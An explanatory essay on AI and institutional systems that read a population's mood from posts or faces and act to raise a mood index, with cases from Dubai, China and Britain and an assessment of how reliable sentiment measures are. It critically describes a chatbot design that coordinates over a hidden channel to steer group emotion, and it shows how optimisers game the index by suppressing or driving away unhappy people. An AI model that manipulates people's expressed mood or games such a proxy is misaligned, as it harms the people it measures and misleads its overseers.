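# What goes wrong when AI optimises a population's measured sentiment

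## What does it mean to optimise a population's measured mood?

Governments, companies and researchers can now estimate the mood of a large group of people without asking them. Software collects the group's social media posts or camera images of their faces, scores each one as positive or negative, and combines the scores into a mood index. This is a single number that summarises the population's measured sentiment over an hour, a day or a week. Optimising the index means choosing actions because they are expected to raise it.

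Hardly anyone who builds or buys a system to optimise a population's mood index cares about the index for its own sake. It is a measurable proxy for what matters, which is how people feel or how well their lives are going. But quite different events can move the index, and only some of them benefit anyone.

### The loop, step by step

Engineers would call this arrangement a closed loop, a system whose measurements determine its next action and whose actions change its next measurements. IEEE's explainer *Closed Loop Systems* contrasts it with an open-loop system, which applies a fixed input and never checks the result. The usual household example is the thermostat, which van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2023) use to introduce their own work in *A framework for designing AI systems that support community wellbeing*. A sensor reads the temperature, and a controller compares the reading with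 a set point the householder chose. If the room is too cold, a switch turns on the heater, and the sensor's next reading is higher.

A mood loop has the same basic structure, but with more steps between the sensor and the switch. The sensor is a stream of posts or a camera. *Temporal patterns of happiness and information in a global social network* (Dodds, Harris and colleagues, 2011) based the Hedonometer, a Twitter happiness index, on nearly 4.6 billion posts by more than 63 million users over 33 months. Even so, such sensors pick up only the people who post or walk past the camera.

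A classifier then turns each post or face into a label or a score. This is called sentiment analysis for text and emotion recognition for faces and voices. The simplest text classifiers count words. *Using Social Media Data to Capture Emotions Before and During COVID-19* (Metzler, Pellert and Garcia, 2022) gives the example of a 25-word tweet that scores 4% anxious because one of its words, "anxiety", is on a list of anxious words. The Hedonometer uses happiness ratings that survey respondents gave to more than 10,000 words. Neural networks trained on hand-labelled posts can also use word order and context, but it is hard to find out why a network gave a post a particular label.

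The next step is to combine these measurements into a score for the whole population. *Measuring Social Well Being in The Big Data Era* (2015) describes Facebook's 2010 "Gross National Happiness" index as the standardised difference between positive and negative word use, calculated daily across about 100 million users. A later index of the same name, which appears in *On a Japanese Subjective Well-Being Indicator Based on Twitter data* (2020), labels every tweet positive, neutral or negative and gives each of three countries an hourly score. The choice of formula affects how much each tweet counts. Metzler and colleagues list two common formulas, one that averages the fraction of emotional words across all tweets and another that calculates the share of tweets with at least one emotional word. A short rant made up mostly of angry words counts far more than a mild grumble under the first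 formula, but the same under the second.

The index then needs a target, such as a set point of 70% positive or "higher than last month". A system instructed to maximise its score has no point at which it stops, unlike a thermostat, which stops heating once the room is warm enough. Van der Maden and colleagues use a textbook definition of AI in which a system is more intelligent the more consistently its actions maximise its goal function. By that definition, a system gets better at optimising mood by finding more ways to raise the number, and it is not required to prefer the ways that help people.

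The last step is an action, such as adding a clerk at the counter, sending a reassuring message, changing the ranking of the posts people see, or removing some posts. The sensor then collects the next batch and the cycle repeats. The comparison with a thermostat is weaker here because people who know about a mood score may post or smile differently, whereas a room's temperature does not depend on whether anyone is reading the thermometer.

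### Who chooses the action

The same sensor, classifier and index can be part of systems that do very different things with the result. Some only inform people, like the Hedonometer, whose readings researchers publish for anyone to look at without any action following automatically. *Sense and the city* (2022), a paper on urban governance, describes a similar use in which planners combine sensed emotion into an "emotion layer" for real-time planning, and criticises it for giving citizens no meaningful part in the process. A dashboard does not create a feedback loop unless someone acts on it, but that distinction is less clear once a manager is accountable for the figure it shows.

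In other systems, officials act in response to the index, as with the cameras that Dubai has used to read customers' moods in government service centres. Van der Maden and colleagues built a similar loop at Delft University of Technology during the COVID-19 pandemic, using a questionnaire called My Wellness Check instead of cameras. After each round, about 20 to 40 students, counsellors, deans and administrators each read several hundred written answers, then met online to discuss which ideas were urgent and which were doable. They sent the resulting list to the university's leadership. This kind of loop is slow, with months between measurements, but the people involved can notice when a score has moved for a silly reason. They can also read comments such as "I want to see people", which a 0-to-10 scale can't capture.

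Software can also choose the action itself. In *Generative Intelligence Systems in the Flow of Group Emotions*, Koch, Nahulan and colleagues (2025) describe such a design for chats and social networks, which also appears in their IBM patent application. Chatbots classify the mood of the people they talk to and pool their readings, and a clustering step identifies the prevalent mood. Another module decides how the chatbots should respond, perhaps with encouragement or a gentle joke, and a generative model writes the messages. The system then checks how the mood changed and adjusts the timing and style of its next messages by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that strengthens whatever scored well. In one configuration, the chatbots coordinate over a hidden channel while they talk to different users. The design includes every part of the loop, but although the abstract promises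 experimental results, the paper contains three imagined use cases and no measurements.

Large platforms already run feed-ranking software at the scale needed to optimise a population's measured mood, but with a different target. Social Media Today reported that X's owner, Elon Musk, has said the company's Grok model will read every post and watch every video, more than 100 million a day, to match users with content that interests them. Ranking that doesn't target mood can still affect emotion. 404 Media (2026) quoted a post by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote that the largest source of ragebait (posts meant to provoke anger) was the part of the ranking that predicts replies, because angry replies led the software to show people more of the same. The company then gave that predictor 15 times the weight for friends' posts, and by Bier's account ragebait fell roughly tenfold.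 Changing one weight changed the emotional tone of what people saw, without anyone first having to feel better.

### What the index is supposed to stand for

A mood index might track affect, life satisfaction or wellbeing, which are easily confused. Affect is the pleasant or unpleasant emotion or mood a person feels at a given time. Life satisfaction is a person's own judgement of their life as a whole, usually given in answer to a survey question. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them, and affect and life satisfaction are two partial measures of it. A nurse halfway through a run of night shifts may feel dreadful but still be highly satisfied with their life as a whole.

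The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes guidelines for national statistics offices, adds eudaimonia, the sense that what one does is worthwhile and that one is competent, autonomous and growing. Eudaimonia, affect and life evaluation together make up subjective wellbeing, which is one part of a broader wellbeing that also includes income, health, safety and social connections. Mood indices fit poorly with the OECD's advice on measurement. The OECD recommends measuring positive and negative feelings separately, because a person can have plenty of both in the same day, and an index of positive minus negative merges them. It also holds that only the person concerned can supply the data, so not even a member of the same household should answer for them, and a classifier that reads strangers' tweets is much further removed from the person than a household member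 is.

The components can also move in opposite directions. Among the Delft students who answered the survey, average life satisfaction rose from 5.3 out of 10 in March 2021 to 6.1 that November. Over the same months, the share who felt they belonged at the university fell from 41% to 33%, and the share who were generally optimistic about the future fell from 51% to 36%.

An index built from posts or faces measures expressed emotion, which is what a person shows in words, face or voice and may differ from what they feel. Metzler and colleagues point out that people write about other people's emotions, and about feelings they have since got over. They also suggest that people use positive words to bond with others or reassure them, perhaps especially when things are going badly. Kross, Verduyn and colleagues (2019), in *Does Counting Emotion Words on Online Social Networks Provide a Window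 Into...*, drew on four studies that asked young adults through the day how they felt. Reported feelings and the emotion words in their Facebook posts did not predict each other. Human judges' ratings of the same people's posts matched reported feelings better, so the posts held some information about feeling that the word counts missed.

### Three ways for the number to rise

A mood index can rise because people feel better, because they feel the same but express themselves differently, or because the system starts counting different people or scoring the same posts differently.

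These look alike from outside, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 residents of a town each write one post per day, and a classifier labels 600 of the posts positive and 400 negative. The index is 60%, and the mayor wants 70%.

| What happens | Positive posts | All posts | Index | Does anyone feel better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 unhappy posters cheer up | 700 | 1,000 | 70% | Yes, 100 people |
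| 100 unhappy posters reword their posts | 700 | 1,000 | 70% | No |
| 143 negative posts disappear | 600 | 857 | 70% | No |

In the bottom row, the index reaches 70% because it measures the share of posts that are positive, and 600 is 70% of about 857. Moderators might delete the negative posts, the sort of action involved in China's campaign against negative emotion online, or the people who wrote them might leave the platform. Adding 334 cheerful messages, from automated accounts if need be, would also bring the index to 70%, or 934 out of 1,334. So would a software update that made the classifier label 100 formerly negative posts as positive. The mayor sees the same figure in every case and can't tell from it which change occurred.

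Much of this happens without anyone intending it. The section *Drifting* of *Bit by Bit*, sociologist Matthew Salganik's book on social research with digital data, describes how big data sources drift as their users, their users' habits and the systems themselves change. During the 2012 US presidential election, the share of political tweets written by women varied from day to day, so an apparent shift in Twitter's mood might only have reflected who was tweeting. During the 2013 Gezi protests in Turkey, people largely stopped using the protest hashtags even as the protests intensified, partly because everyone already knew the topic.

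Changing the instrument can greatly change a population's measured mood, even if people feel the same. Metzler and colleagues ran two classifiers on British tweets from the spring of 2019. A word list found about 6% of male users expressing sadness, and a neural network found about 15%. If a city switched from the word list to the network, its measured sadness would more than double. Survey results also depend on the method, but less so. The OECD notes that people report higher wellbeing over the telephone than face to face, and lower wellbeing on the web, though the web difference may be small.

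A system that tries out actions and keeps whatever raises a population's measured mood will keep a change that drives gloomy people away as readily as one that cheers them up. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking the real goal once it becomes the target.

### What kinds of evidence exist

No published study seems to have followed a whole loop, from the sensor through the index and the action to an independent measure of wellbeing. The Delft project comes nearest, and it suggests how hard such a study would be. Students' average life satisfaction was 6.4 in June 2020, then fell to 5.3 and partly recovered. The actions that the surveys prompted may have contributed to the recovery, but pandemic restrictions also changed over those months, the number of students who completed the survey dropped from 2,604 to 1,492, and the designers revised the questions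 between rounds. Van der Maden and colleagues say that their results cannot prove that the whole system works. Their controlled experiment, with 1,719 participants, tested the questionnaire.

The other evidence concerns separate links. Validation studies compare an index with what people say when asked, as Metzler and colleagues did with weekly polls of about 2,000 British adults. These studies provide evidence about the sensor and the classifier when nobody is trying to change the score. Experiments change what people see, or who is watching them, and record the response, usually without an index steering anything. Deployed systems show what officials and companies do, but records of those actions don't measure how anyone felt.

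Simulations and theory can model a complete feedback loop. *Feedback dynamics in Politics* (2025) models politicians whose tone affects engagement and who adjust their tone in response. Average tone in the next period equals current tone multiplied by an inertia factor, plus weighted terms for engagement. With moderate feedback, tone settles either smoothly or after some swings. This result applies only to expressed tone, because the model doesn't include feelings.

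*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions* (2025) argues that researchers have to study a platform and its users as one system to understand how the platform influences them. If that is true of opinions, it is probably true of mood, and then findings about each part of the system can't simply be combined to explain the whole. For example, a classifier that measured people's feelings accurately while nobody acted on its output may become inaccurate once someone does.

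## Which systems already read a population's mood and act on it?

Several public bodies already run parts of a loop that measures a population's mood and acts on it, and Dubai has run nearly all of one. Its government put cameras and feedback buttons in service centres, turned the readings into percentages and set a target for the whole city. China has gone much further in changing what its population expresses, but it is harder to show that a mood score prompted its actions. In Britain, the company that owns the railway's tracks and largest stations tested cameras with software that could read emotions. It may not have taken any emotion readings, and it apparently did nothing with any it took.

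The evidence for these systems is uneven. Governments announce projects more readily than they publish results, and much of what outsiders know about Chinese police equipment comes from its vendors. Procurement records are better evidence than vendors' claims because they show that an agency intended to buy a system, but they don't show whether anyone used it.

### Dubai's cameras

In March 2019 Dubai's Roads and Transport Authority (RTA) announced cameras at four of its "customer happiness centres", the offices where residents deal with the agency in person. According to RTA's *Artificial intelligence to measure customer's happiness* (2019), software analyses customers' facial expressions before and after their transactions, without saving the images. The ratings go to a dashboard that updates instantly. When a centre's rating falls below a preset level, the system texts and e-mails the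 people responsible so that they can raise it.

The system compares a mood reading with a set point, much as a thermostat does with temperature, but it alerts a manager instead of triggering a switch. RTA did not publish the set point or explain how the software converts an expression into a percentage.

In August, RTA's *Using AI-powered cameras to measure customers' happiness index* (2019) reported that the cameras had screened 26,476 customers in the first half of the year.

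| Centre | Customers screened | Lowest rating | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Awir | 12,002 | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Umm Ramool | 5,446 | 85.7% | 92.3% |
| Al Barsha | 4,657 | 86.0% | 89.2% |
| Deira | 4,371 | 85.7% | 88.2% |

The lowest ratings at four separate offices were oddly close, within 0.4 percentage points of one another. Managers may have stepped in whenever a rating approached 85%, which would mean the loop worked as intended. The software may also rarely give a crowd of ordinary faces a lower rating, or the similarity could be a coincidence. It isn't possible to tell which from the published figures.

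Ahmed Mahboub, RTA's executive director for customer happiness, cautioned that changes in the index did not reflect the quality or speed of service, because a customer might look unhappy for personal reasons. Comparing each face before and after the transaction should help, since someone worried about a sick child will probably look worried both times. But RTA published only overall ratings, without the before-and-after changes. In the same announcement, Mahboub said that the index was associated with the level of service and encouraged "positive competition" between centres. That is hard to reconcile with his caution. If his caution is right, staff were competing on a number that depended partly on customers' personal circumstances.

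RTA said it aimed to improve service, which affects how customers feel. However, its announcements do not describe any specific alert or how a manager responded to one, and the only outcome they report is the camera rating. A manager could restore that rating by opening another counter, or by telling clerks to get customers to smile before they leave.

More than 18 months after the cameras were installed, Khaleej Times reported that RTA had added software to check whether visitors were wearing face masks, with a claimed accuracy of 99.1%. The cameras produced daily figures that officials could use to take action over unmasked visitors, which shows how easily a mood sensor can be turned into a tool for enforcing rules. Masks also hide the mouth, so customers who followed the rule gave the happiness software less of an expression to score.

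RTA does not seem to have published any camera mood ratings since 2019 or announced that it stopped taking them, so it is unclear what happened to the readings. Dubai Media Office's *RTA opens two smart customer happiness centres* describes a 2023 plan to convert three of the four camera sites into "hybrid" centres. One of them, Umm Ramool, has since reopened with 97 services instead of 72, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA opens two redeveloped hybrid customer happiness centres*.

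### Dubai's 95% target

The cameras were a small pilot compared with the Happiness Meter, which Dubai launched in 2015 and still uses. Customers press one of three cartoon faces (happy, neutral or unhappy) at a counter, on a website or in an app. *Smart Dubai Happiness Meter in Dubai, United Arab Emirates* (Geray, 2019) reports more than 22.5 million votes and over 650,000 comments by the end of 2018. City leaders could follow the results live, down to individual counters. Geray worked for Smart Dubai, the government office that ran the meter.

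Customers choose a face on the meter themselves, so it doesn't have to guess their mood from their expressions or words. In that respect it is a better sensor than a camera. It still has the other parts of a mood loop, since Smart Dubai combined the votes into a citywide index and set a target for it. In Gulf News' *Happiness agenda marks one year*, the office's director general, Aisha bin Bishr, gave the goal as a rise from 89% to 95% by 2021. The score for 2016 was already 90%, and Smart Dubai (2019) announced the same score for 2018.

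Votes at service centres made up 70% of the 2018 happiness index, and the other 30% was the "rate of interactions" with the meter on websites and apps. Taken literally, that 30% depended on how often people used the online meter, whichever face they pressed. The announcement may just be badly worded, but if it isn't, an agency could have raised its score by showing the meter to more people.

Smart Dubai also named the highest scorers in each category of agency. Among medium-sized agencies with more than 20,000 votes, Dubai Customs came first with 97.49% and Dubai Courts third with 76.99%. A court has to rule against some of the people it serves, so it presumably starts at a disadvantage however polite its clerks are. In a separate exercise that combined a customer happiness index with mystery-shopper visits, Dubai gave every underperforming agency two weeks to submit an improvement plan,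 according to the local news report *Revealed*. The Public Prosecution had come last, with 77.8%. Dubai Customs, which came first in its category on the meter, was also near the bottom with 81.8%, although the two scores may come from different years.

Accounting and Business' *Smart city* (2019) quoted bin Bishr as saying that 90% was "something to be proud of" but that the target remained 95% by the end of 2021. No meter score for 2021 seems to be public. Smart Dubai's *Happiness Meter* page gives 96% for 2023 and 92% for the whole period since 2015, so the index passed the target, possibly two years late. The government's separate customer index was 86.3% in 2021, according to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves employee happiness results*, and had reached 93.8% by 2024, according to Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed approves results of 2024 Dubai Government Customer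 and Employee* (2025). Live scoring continues under the name Instant Happiness Index, on which the city's electricity and water utility reported a score of 98.9% for 2025 (DEWA, 2026).

Better service may well explain much of the rise. Geray writes that several agencies improved their scores by acting promptly on ratings and comments. This is plausible, but the case study gives no before-and-after figures for any of them. The people counted also changed as the number of participating organisations grew from 172 in 2018 to 196, and people using a quick mobile service probably give higher ratings than people who have had to queue.

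Even a perfectly measured 96% would describe only how people felt about a transaction they had just completed. Smart Dubai's stated ambition was much broader, to make Dubai the happiest city on earth. The emirate asks about people's lives separately, in a social survey. *Dubai survey shows rising quality of life, high happiness* reports a happiness score of 8.6, presumably out of 10, for 2024–2025. Nobody appears to have tested whether that score correlates with the meter's readings.

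### China's campaign against negative emotions

On 22 September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, opened a two-month campaign against "maliciously inciting negative emotions" on social media, short-video and livestreaming platforms. Wang (2025), in *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'*, lists the four categories of speech it targeted:

- inciting extreme antagonism between groups
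- promoting fear and anxiety
- stoking online violence and hostility
- excessively amplifying pessimism and negativity

The last category is the most relevant here, because it covers a mood that many people had good reason to express. Wang connects the campaign to public frustration over youth unemployment, social pressure and relations between men and women. The regulator targeted the expression of this mood, and its notice did not directly address any of these causes.

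Zhang Xuefeng, an education influencer with 65 million followers across several platforms, often talked about how hard it was for graduates to find jobs. On the campaign's first day, platforms banned all of Zhang's accounts. Officials gave no reason, but Wang infers that the talk of unemployment was the likely cause. The accounts came back a month later, again without explanation. In the first livestream after that, Zhang told viewers that every university subject had great potential and that graduates in any field could find satisfying work. A sentiment classifier would score this message as much more positive than the earlier ones, though the job market had presumably changed little in a month.

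The regulator relies on platforms to remove most of the posts. On 11 September, shortly before the campaign began, it penalised Xiaohongshu, a large social network known abroad as RedNote, for "undermining the online ecosystem", which other companies could take as a warning. Wang writes that because the campaign's criteria were vague, platforms played safe by restricting or deleting posts indiscriminately. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, argues that the vagueness is deliberate, since companies that don't know exactly what is banned will avoid anything close to it. He describes the campaign as one of a series of "special actions", including a three-month one against misuse of AI and a two-month one against misinformation earlier the same year, and sees the need for another as a sign that they don't work.

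The regulator's head, Zhuang Rongwen, wrote in a Communist Party journal in December 2026 that between 2021 and 2025 the regulator ran more than 60 special operations, removed 828 million items and took action against 170 million accounts (published in English on a translation blog by Cowhig, 2026). That averages about 450,000 items removed a day. The totals cover every campaign in the series, including earlier ones against things like fraud and pornography, so the number of gloomy posts removed can't be worked out from them. Zhuang wrote that the operations had effectively curbed unhealthy tendencies online, but his supporting figures are counts of removals, which don't measure whether anyone became less anxious.

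There is also no public evidence that a mood index triggered the 2025 campaign, or that officials used one to decide when it had succeeded. They clearly disliked their impression of the public mood, but it is unknown whether that impression came from software, reports by local officials or their own reading of the internet.

### How Chinese platforms monitor opinion

A monitoring industry that could supply such an index exists. Global Voices describes "public opinion monitoring" as a business with tens of thousands of workers that is now shifting from manual searches to AI. The fullest account is *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation. It draws on procurement documents, company filings, product descriptions and job advertisements.

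As they describe it, public-opinion management starts with software that follows discussions across platforms and picks out topics gaining attention. Compliance teams watch live dashboards for sudden rises in sensitive keywords, shifts in sentiment and anything that might become what officials call a public opinion incident. The response can be to delete posts, reduce how many people see them, promote approved messages or join the conversation to steer it. AI systems can delete banned material within seconds. They pass borderline cases, such as satire and coded language, to human reviewers, whose corrections help engineers retrain the software.

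Most of the people in this loop are not senior. In ASPI's sample of 100 job advertisements from 2025, content reviewers typically earned 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (roughly 420 to 840 US dollars). Employers asked for "political acumen" and a sense of which news might become sensitive, which suggests that the software still lacked both.

This would be a closed loop if bad sentiment readings led teams to remove negative posts, because the removals would improve the next reading. The link from reading to removal is an inference. Ryan and colleagues document dashboards that track sentiment and tools that remove posts, and they show that the same companies use or sell both. But their case studies describe products and do not follow any episode in which a drop in sentiment led someone to delete something. Spikes in banned keywords might explain most removals, with the mood of the posts mattering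 little.

Some of the evidence is weaker still. Eefung, a company in Changsha that analyses sentiment for government and corporate clients, claims in its marketing to offer round-the-clock early warnings and a tool that makes analysts more than ten times as fast at writing opinion reports. A state laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing is developing language models for Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean, with the stated goal of building a "prevention and control platform" that combines sentiment analysis, early warning and decision-making. The platform would come close to a full system for reading the mood of particular ethnic groups and acting on it, but it is still a research aim, and the Chinese government has so far only tested some systems of this kind. Global Voices also reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 items, which included instructions for an AI model to sort sensitive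 content into 38 categories. The dataset's origin is unknown, so it isn't clear which organisation used it, if any did.

A rule on recommendation software is better documented, and it affects mood more directly than deletion does. Since March 2022, Chinese law has required platforms that personalise what users see to "actively spread positive energy", which in practice usually means praise for Party policies and national achievements. In 2023, Tencent changed how its WeChat app ranks short videos to favour content that regulators called wholesome and positive. The law regulates what people see, apparently on the assumption that this will change how they feel or at least what they post, but it sets no mood score for platforms to reach.

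### Emotion sensing in prisons and police stations

Chinese prisons provide the clearest reported case of staff acting on a machine's reading of emotion. Ryan and colleagues report that Panyu Prison in Guangzhou introduced a facial-recognition roll-call system that flags prisoners who appear angry, prompting a prison psychologist to intervene. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan has said it uses the AI model DeepSeek to combine inmates' files with records of their conversations and behaviour, and to warn staff of "abnormal emotional fluctuations" in individual inmates.

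Neither institution appears to have published an index for its inmates as a group, so these systems monitor and respond to individuals. They do have a controlled population, regular readings and staff who can act the same day, which is more than most city governments can manage. The purpose of the response is ambiguous. A psychologist might find out why a man is angry and address the cause, or might simply make clear that he should stop looking angry. Ryan and colleagues worry about the second possibility, warning that such systems could punish prisoners for normal emotional expression. They don't report whether anyone at Panyu or Wuhan felt better, and the accuracy of the face readings is a separate problem.

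Police equipment is harder to assess, because most of the recent reporting comes from trade fairs. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a camera that the surveillance company Tiandy showed at a Beijing exhibition in June 2026. The camera measures heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen and blood flow in up to six people at once, who must stand in front of it for about 10 seconds. Tiandy said the results were more than 90% accurate and recommended the camera for the area where suspects wait for interrogation, where four cameras could cover two dozen people. Even if the measurements are right, a suspect's racing heart while waiting for interrogation doesn't reveal much about what they are feeling, or why.

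Companies at the exhibition also claimed to assess suspects' mental state and the risk they posed. Lee (2026), summarising Zhang's story for the South Korean newspaper ETNews, adds that some of the systems were reportedly already in use in investigations and detention facilities. This second-hand report is weaker evidence than the Panyu account, which at least identifies a prison and describes what happens after a flag.

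*How to catch a baddie* (Tay, 2026) describes facial analysis and AI lie detection on display at another police fair in September. It also cites *China Daily* figures showing that national spending on public-security information technology rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 25.5 billion in 2025. That spending covers all kinds of police computing, so the figures show that the vendors have a customer with a large budget, but not what that customer wants from them.

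*How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study in which the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group in Washington, examined more than 300,000 government and company records about surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. The group found them by searching for phrases common in the security system, such as "Eliminate Unseen Threats". These procurement records are good evidence that agencies there were buying surveillance systems on a large scale. Showing that officials used the systems to read the population's mood and act on it would also require a contract that specifies emotion sensing and a record of what officials did with the readings.

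### Cameras at British stations

Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs most of Britain's rail infrastructure, began testing AI on station cameras in 2022. Railnews (2024) listed six of its major stations, including London Euston, Leeds and Glasgow Central, and three smaller ones where train companies had apparently run similar trials. The trials mostly used the software to detect trespassers, overcrowding, bicycle thieves and slippery floors, rather than mood.

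The part that did concern mood became public in June 2024, after the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch obtained documents through a freedom of information request. Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) puts the number of stations at eight. Cameras photographed passengers as they crossed a "virtual tripwire" near the ticket barriers, and the system sent the pictures to Amazon's image-analysis software, Rekognition. According to The Week's *How AI is used in UK train stations*, the documents described the software as predicting travellers' age, gender and "potential emotions". Security Today's *UK train stations tested CCTV cameras with emotion recognition tech* quotes a line from them about a "customer emotion metric" that could measure satisfaction. Network Rail also suggested that the data could increase advertising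 and retail income.

Network Rail denied that it had analysed anyone's emotions. *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers' emotions* (Lancefield, 2024) reports that a spokesperson accepted that images had gone to Amazon's software to record details such as gender and age range, and said that this part of the programme had ended. The denial could be true even if the software produced guesses about emotion, as long as nobody at Network Rail looked at them. Big Brother Watch complained to the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator.

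Nobody has produced a mood index from these trials, or any evidence that staff acted on one. The documents are mainly interesting for what Network Rail was considering. It could have used a satisfaction score to find and improve the stations that made people miserable. It could equally have used the emotion data to sell advertising, which can be very profitable without improving anyone's journey.

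A separate trial at Willesden Green, a London Underground station, did use cameras to alert staff. The Week reports that the software could recognise up to 77 situations and flagged aggressive behaviour, among other things. But it detected behaviour rather than mood, so it would not alert staff just because a passenger was unhappy.

### How closed and how automated the loops are

The table lists the systems from the most closed feedback loop to the least, judged by how well the public record connects a mood reading to an action and that action to a later reading.

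| System | How a reading leads to action | What software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubai's Happiness Meter | Agencies get scores and comments, leaders watch them live, and new votes follow | Adds up votes and displays them | Vote, then decide what to change |
| Panyu Prison's roll call | An angry face brings a psychologist, and roll call comes round again | Reads faces and flags anger | Intervene with the prisoner |
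| RTA's cameras | A low rating sends an alert, with no public record of the response | Reads faces, rates centres, sends alerts | Decide whether and how to respond |
| Chinese opinion management | Teams see sentiment and can remove posts, but the link between the two is inferred | Scans, scores, ranks and deletes posts | Set the rules and judge hard cases |
| The 2025 campaign | No known index | Helps platforms to find and remove posts | Choose targets and penalise platforms |
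| Network Rail's trials | No known action | Estimated age and gender, and possibly emotion | Nothing, as far as anyone has shown |

The Happiness Meter is listed above Panyu because it produces a score for a population and that score has had a public target. Panyu could reasonably go first, since its steps are the most direct.

Ranking the same systems by automation gives a different order. Chinese opinion management comes first, because its software can both read the public mood and act on it. RTA's cameras and Panyu's roll call come next, because they sense and send alerts automatically but leave the response to people. The 2025 campaign ranks below them, since officials chose its targets even if software did much of the deleting. Network Rail's trials follow because they automated only the sensing. The Happiness Meter is last, because customers do the sensing and officials do the rest.

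The system most clearly tied to a population's score is the least automated, and no mood score has been confirmed to steer the most automated one. None of these systems is known to let software choose actions to raise a population's mood index, as the chatbot design by Koch and colleagues would. But every part of such a system is already in use somewhere, and Chinese platforms would mainly need to make sentiment the trigger for tools they already have.

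## How well do social media posts show how a population feels?

Posts can track a community's daily mood quite closely, at least over a few eventful weeks. They are much less reliable for deciding which of two places is happier, and they reveal little about how any one person feels. The results also depend heavily on the scoring method, and the simplest methods have tended to give higher scores to American counties whose residents were less satisfied with their lives.

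### How a word list scores text

The Hedonometer uses a word list called LabMT ("language assessment by Mechanical Turk"). Dodds and colleagues took the 5,000 most frequent words from each of four sources (Twitter, Google's digitised books, song lyrics and the New York Times) and merged them into a list of 10,222. They then asked people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to rate how each word made them feel, from 1 for sad to 9 for happy. Each word's score is the average of 50 ratings. "Laughter" scored 8.50 and "terrorist" 1.30.

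A text's score is the average rating of its words, where a word counts as many times as it appears:

score = (h₁f₁ + h₂f₂ + … + hₙfₙ) ÷ (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here h is a word's happiness rating and f is the number of times it occurs. Dodds and colleagues first drop every word rated between 4 and 6, because words like "the" and "of" are so common that they would pull every text towards 5. That leaves 3,686 words, which make up about 23% of the words in their tweets.

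The sentence "The reunion lost the food truck" describes a small disappointment, but it scores 5.72, on the happy side of neutral. That score is the average of "reunion" (6.96), "lost" (2.76) and "food" (7.44), and it leaves out the neutral words "the" (4.98) and "truck" (5.48). Word order makes no difference, so "The food truck lost the reunion" would get the same score.

Dodds and colleagues accept that their method is unreliable for single sentences. They intend it for very large amounts of text, where many of the errors cancel out. The index fell, as it should, after the earthquakes in Chile in 2010 and Japan in 2011. But averaging doesn't remove the error when many people use the same misleading words on the same day. On 24 May 2010, the index dropped partly because viewers were discussing the final episode of the TV series *Lost*. Its lowest score in three years came on the day people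 learned of Osama bin Laden's death. Many Americans were presumably relieved or celebrating, but they used negative words like "terrorist".

Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), another popular tool, uses lists of words that experts compiled for positive emotion, negative emotion and so on, rather than ratings. A text's score for each category is the share of its words that appear on that list. "Lol good one" scores 67% for positive emotion whether the writer is sincere or sarcastic, because "lol" and "good" are both on the positive list.

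### How trained models differ

Developers train a model on labelled texts, and it learns which features of the language predict the labels, rather than starting with a list of happy words. It can therefore learn that "not good" is negative.

The labels used to train the model can come from several places. If annotators judge whether sentences sound positive, the model learns how writing comes across to a reader. If people share their posts and answer a survey, the model learns which language goes with high life satisfaction. Developers can also combine all the tweets from a county and train the model to predict the county's average survey answer. This last kind of model doesn't have to detect emotion. If people in satisfied counties often mention skiing, the model learns to predict higher satisfaction from mentions of skiing.

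### Ranking American counties

In *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020) compared all these methods on the same data. They used over a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 with known locations, and 1.73 million responses to a Gallup wellbeing survey from the same years. Across the 1,208 US counties that had enough tweets and at least 300 survey respondents, they correlated each county's text scores with its residents' average survey answers. A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

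Counties whose tweets contained more positive words tended to have lower life satisfaction, with r = −0.21 for LIWC's positive list and −0.27 for LabMT. Their residents also reported less happiness and more sadness. These correlations are weak, but a measure unrelated to wellbeing would have shown correlations near zero. LIWC's negative list did better, since more negative words went with lower wellbeing.

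Estimates from models trained on labelled sentences or on individuals' survey answers correlated with the county survey results in the right direction. Models trained on the county survey itself did best, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. Even a correlation of 0.64 leaves nearly 60% of the variation between counties unexplained, and these models had an advantage because Jaidka and colleagues tested them on the same kind of data they were trained on. No method predicted worry well, which would be a problem for a government that mainly wanted to know whether its citizens were anxious.

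A few very common words caused much of the error in the word lists' results. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of all the positive words LIWC counted, and counties where people used them more had lower wellbeing and lower incomes. "Lol" can signal amusement, flirting, irony or sympathy, so it isn't a reliable sign of happiness anywhere. Its use also varies with region and social class, which is a bigger problem for ranking places. People in the South and Southeast used the misleading positive words more often.

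Some negative words, such as "frustrating", "embarrassing" and "dangerous", were more common in happier counties, probably because older and better-educated people use them more. Scores from LIWC's positive list and from LabMT both correlated at about −0.4 with an index of education and income, so both lists were partly measuring lower education and income.

When Jaidka and colleagues removed three words from LIWC, its correlation with reported happiness went from −0.13 to 0.13. Removing 15 words from LabMT changed its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. Both correlations became positive but remained weak, since even 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation. The researchers chose the words after seeing which ones skewed the results, so removing the same words may not work in another country or decade.

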